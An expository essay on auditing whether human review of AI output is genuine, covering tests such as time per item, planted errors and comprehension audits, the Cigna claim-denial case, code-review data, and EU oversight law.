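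The assumption of fixed capacity is also doubtful. A conference that requires authors to review gains reviewers as submissions grow, and ICLR's reviews have kept pace, though they have become shorter. Machine checks would help more. In the example, if machines could verify 40% of papers at any volume, polish would be worth at most 0.6 × 16 = 9.6, just below the threshold of 10. You and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which AI reruns code, repeats experiments with different random settings and links each claim to its evidence instead of imitating human reviews. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which access to code, logs and records of the runs raised audit accuracy from 55% to 82%.

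The model also leaves out any punishment for authors whose claims fail a check. At a checked share of 25%, polish is worth 12 and careful work 10, so an expected loss of more than 2 would restore the incentive to work carefully. Since one paper in four is checked, the penalty would have to exceed 8. At a checked share of 10%, it would have to exceed 44. You and colleagues do propose random audits of accepted papers, with the findings published as corrections. They acknowledge that audits requiring a lot of computing could disadvantage poorer research groups.

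Researchers also have motives that the model ignores, such as wanting to be right or expecting colleagues to build on their results. You et al. say their theory would be wrong or incomplete if scores still tracked quality in a field with high verification pressure and noisy proxies. The nearest evidence so far is a finding, cited by Wang et al., that acceptance at ICLR has become a weaker predictor of later citations. But citations are also a proxy, as You et al. argue. A conference could test the model more directly by fully verifying a random sample of submissions each year and comparing the results with the reviewers' scores.

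## Testing whether human review is real

Organisations often tell auditors, managers and regulators that a person reviews their AI output. That review could be an hour's check or a single click, and the sign-off looks the same either way. An auditor therefore has to find out whether the reviewers can do a real check, and then whether they do one.

### Conditions for a real review

| Condition | Evidence to ask for | Sign that it is missing |
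|---|---|---|
| Time | Reviewers' hours and the number of items they approve | Approvals come faster than anyone could read |
| Information | The screen that reviewers see | It shows the AI's conclusion but no sources |
| Competence | Reviewers' training and their results on known errors | Reviewers could not say what a wrong answer would look like |
| Authority to refuse | What happened after the last few refusals | A refusal needs a manager's consent and an approval does not |
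| A decision that can still change the outcome | The times of approval and of action | The action comes first, or goes ahead after a refusal |

All five have to hold. An expert with plenty of time still can't verify a rent without access to the lease, and finding an error makes no difference if the company has already signed. Jarmak advises assigning responsibility only where control exists, which rules out naming a reviewer just to have a name on the file.

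### Time per item

The easiest test compares the time reviewers spend with the time a review takes. Suppose the office claims that its five reviewers read and approve all 1,000 reports a week. Together they have 150 hours a week, and a report takes 21 minutes to read, so they could read at most 428. They must have approved at least 572 without reading them in full.

A well-documented case of this kind predates generative AI and involves a simpler algorithm. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, a large American health insurer, rejected claims. A program called PXDX checked whether each test or treatment was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the program marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed the denial. Many states require such a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.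 Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours every weekday, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim, so the conclusion that claims got little review does not depend on the 1.2-second average.

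Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it reviewed claims after treatment, so patients lost no care. On the reported facts, the doctors were qualified and could in principle have refused to sign, but they had neither the time nor the information to judge a claim. Cigna could have seen this in its own records, since it sent the doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

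Review times can show that a check did not happen, but they can't prove that one did, because a report may stay open on a reviewer's screen over lunch. Averages can also mislead. If reviewers check 150 reports for an hour each and click through the other 850, the average is nine minutes, which describes neither group. An auditor should therefore ask how long reviewers spent on each item and how thorough the organisation claims the check was, since a few seconds may be enough to confirm one date against a document on the same screen.

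### Approvals without comment

The next test is the share of approvals that carry no comment or correction. At the software company whose output tripled, about half of all pull requests were approved this way, but even a careful reviewer often finds nothing to correct. If 4% of reports contain a serious error and a reviewer catches 60% of those, the reviewer will find a serious error in only 2.4% of reports. Someone who checks 30 reports a week has a 48% chance of finding none in a given week.

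A lack of reported errors is more informative over a longer run of reports. At the same rates, the chance of finding no serious error in 300 reports is below 0.1%. Either the reports are better than the office believes or the reviewer is not checking them. Comparing reviewers who handle similar work can help show which is true. However, reviewers who know that their comments are being counted can appear diligent by making trivial corrections, such as fixing a comma in every report.

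### The rate of overruling

Reviewers may rarely overrule an AI system because it is good or because they are not paying attention, but organisations sometimes cite a low overrule rate as evidence that the system is good. The two reviewers below each handle 1,000 reports.

| | Good system, careful reviewer | Weaker system, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with a serious error | 5 | 40 |
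| Share of them that the reviewer catches | 80% | 10% |
| Reports overruled | 4 | 4 |
| Errors that escape | 1 | 36 |

A high override rate doesn't prove that the review is good, because the reviewer may be rejecting correct work. To interpret the rate, someone else has to recheck the overruled reports and a random sample of the approved ones.

Appeals can provide part of this second opinion. A later ProPublica report quotes a congressional committee chair on Cigna's plans under Medicare Advantage, a public insurance scheme run through private companies. The chair said patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and about 80% of those refusals were overturned on appeal. So about 16 of every 100 refusals were overturned, and nobody independently examined the 80 or so that weren't appealed. These were not PXDX denials. Cigna expected only 5% of people to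 appeal those, so even a very high error rate would have produced few reversals.

### Planted errors

The office can measure the detection rate directly by planting errors in reports and counting how many the reviewers catch. So far, the running example has assumed a rate of 60% for an hour's check. Suppose the office plants one serious error in each of 50 reports, mixes them into the reviewers' normal work over ten weeks, and finds that they catch 30. The estimate is 30/50, or 60%. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

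0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) = 0.6 ± 0.136

or about 46% to 74%. The result is enough to reject a manager's claim that review catches 90% of errors, but not to show whether reviewers catch more than half. Narrowing the range to five points either side would take about 370 planted errors.

This uncertainty carries over into estimates that rely on the detection rate. If reviewers detect 60% of errors, finding four in a random sample of 150 reports implies a true error rate of 4.4%. If the detection rate could be anywhere between 46% and 74%, the true error rate could be anywhere from 3.6% to 5.8%, before allowing for chance in the sample itself.

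Fifty planted errors split among five reviewers gives each reviewer ten, which is far too few to rank them. A reviewer who catches six of ten could have a true detection rate from about 30% to over 80%. A small test can still expose someone who reads nothing, because a reviewer with a 60% rate would miss five planted errors in a row only 1% of the time.

The result depends on which errors the office plants. It should copy real errors from its records, including omissions, instead of altering digits at random. It also has to record how many correct reports the same reviewers reject, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. One person outside the review team should keep a list of the planted errors, and the software should block any report containing one from release, even after a reviewer approves it.

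Planting five errors a week takes five of the team's 150 hours. If reviewers otherwise draw reports at random, it also raises the share of faulty reports among those they check from 4% to about 7%, which may make them more alert. The test could then overstate how well they did before it began. If the office keeps planting errors, any extra alertness is a benefit.

The auditor should check whether each caught error was corrected in the final output. In the London case of the false diabetes diagnosis, the reviewer noticed the mistake, but the uncorrected summary still entered the patient's record. A test that measured only whether the reviewer noticed the error would have counted this as a success. Planted errors also cannot show how reviewers would handle a type of error that nobody thought to plant.

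### Asking reviewers to explain what they approved

In the last test, an auditor picks a recent approval and asks the reviewer to explain it without AI help. For the Leeds warehouse, the auditor might ask which figure the recommendation depends on, which document confirmed it, what nobody checked and what would have led to a refusal. Follow-up questions matter because a reviewer can memorize a summary but is unlikely to prepare for every question it might raise.

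In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) turn this idea into a formal procedure for companies that develop the most advanced AI. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Under their proposal, independent auditors choose a piece of research or software and call in the people responsible, at short notice, for a meeting of up to about 90 minutes. The participants may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

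For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to explain the design, how the code behaves and why the team made its choices. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry fully can. If they fail, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until they can show that they understand it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would have its authority to release anything suspended.

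Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example of a program that runs AI training experiments and automatically passes on the best model. The program's team describes the design well but wrongly says that it excludes any run that stops early. The code replaces such a run's missing scores with the median score of the finished runs, so the program could select that run's model. The code has passed every software test and the team has reviewed every change, but only a follow-up question reveals the mistake.

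The number of audits needed depends on how common such failures are. If a share f of approvals would fail, the chance of finding at least one in n random audits is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Sampling therefore works well against widespread loss of understanding but poorly against an isolated lapse. It also takes a lot of time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of the company's time.

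Nobody has tried the procedure at an AI company. Its grades may vary between auditors, and auditors who depend on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail it. Someone can also pass when their work is wrong. In a second fictional example, an engineer passes despite a flawed analysis because she understands what she did and can discuss its weaknesses. The test shows whether someone can answer for the work, so an organisation still needs to plant errors to find out how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

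### Evidence from AI research code

Bodkin and colleagues examined whether human attention is declining, using 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests. They counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

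| | January–March 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, no sign of AI use | 77–78% | 79% |
| Reviewed, signs of AI use | None detected | 71% |
| Reviewed, high-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, no sign of AI use | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, signs of AI use | None detected | 1.4 |

The share of ordinary pull requests that people reviewed hardly changed. It fell sharply only for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, usually with automation tools. Much of that fall comes from repositories that joined the data later. In repositories active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026.

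The eight-point gap between pull requests with and without signs of AI use also depends on how repositories are weighted. The table's percentages weight every pull request equally, so repositories with the most pull requests dominate. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted repositories by their number of core contributors, the shares were almost identical, at 78.1% with signs of AI use and 78.2% without. The gap therefore seems to come from repositories that merge many AI-written changes per core contributor, rather than from a general habit of reviewing AI code less.

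The clearest decline is in comments per 1,000 lines, which fell by more than half. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers may be paying less attention. But the average reviewed pull request without signs of AI use also grew, from about 370 changed lines to 600. Multiplying the comment rate by the average size gives about 1.4 comments per pull request in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, a fall of roughly a quarter. Pull requests with signs of AI use also received about 1.1. Reviewers were therefore writing slightly fewer comments on much larger changes. That matters if larger changes need more scrutiny, but the decline is smaller than the rate per line suggests.

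The data also miss much AI use, because many tools leave no trace in the code's history. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests had signs of AI. Bodkin and colleagues call this a minimum, so the pull requests without such signs include some AI-written code. Public projects may also differ from the internal work of AI companies. Most importantly, the number of comments does not measure how well anyone understood the code, and Bodkin and colleagues propose using such figures only to decide where to audit.

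### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many used in recruitment, education and access to essential services. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses.

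These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says they will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties, attributes the heavy burden of compliance partly to delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision.

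An organisation could meet much of Article 14 without showing that its reviewers catch errors. Telling reviewers about automation bias may not protect them from it, and in the chatbot experiments people followed most of the wrong answers even with pay and immediate feedback. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point out that responsibility is divided unevenly between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer controls their workload. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and an auditor can ask for evidence of each.

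Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having someone sign each decision, but European regulators have said that oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

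Courts have taken a similar view. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic in Uber's decisions to close certain drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Human approval at the lender may therefore not be enough to take the score outside Article 22. Neither court set a minimum time per case or a required detection rate, so an organisation has to show by other means that its reviewers actually make the decisions.

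The European Commission's proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms (Green, 2021). He argued that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies also do harm. A government agency can answer criticism of a faulty tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the tool's supplier can blame that official.

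Green therefore proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify doing so and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

One reply is that people sometimes do oversee algorithms well. Green himself cites a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and others of staff who used a risk score to screen reports of child abuse. The staff were less likely to follow the score when a technical fault had made it wrong. Bodkin and colleagues cite Sterz and others (2024), who set out conditions under which oversight can be effective, including that the overseer is morally responsible for the outcome and has fitting intentions. On this view, the fault lies in rules that require only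 that a person be present.

That reply fits much of Green's proposal, because he would allow oversight that an agency has shown to work. A planted-error test could provide the evidence. If an agency had to publish a detection rate of 46% to 74%, it could no longer present the official's signature as a guarantee, and the public could judge whether that many missed errors were acceptable.

His other requirement, a justification for using the algorithm at all, is harder to meet by improving review. Suppose a city uses past arrests to predict who will commit a crime. Even if an official catches every case in which the program misread a person's record, the predictions will still reflect where the police made arrests. Reviewers of individual cases cannot correct that, however much time and authority the city gives them.
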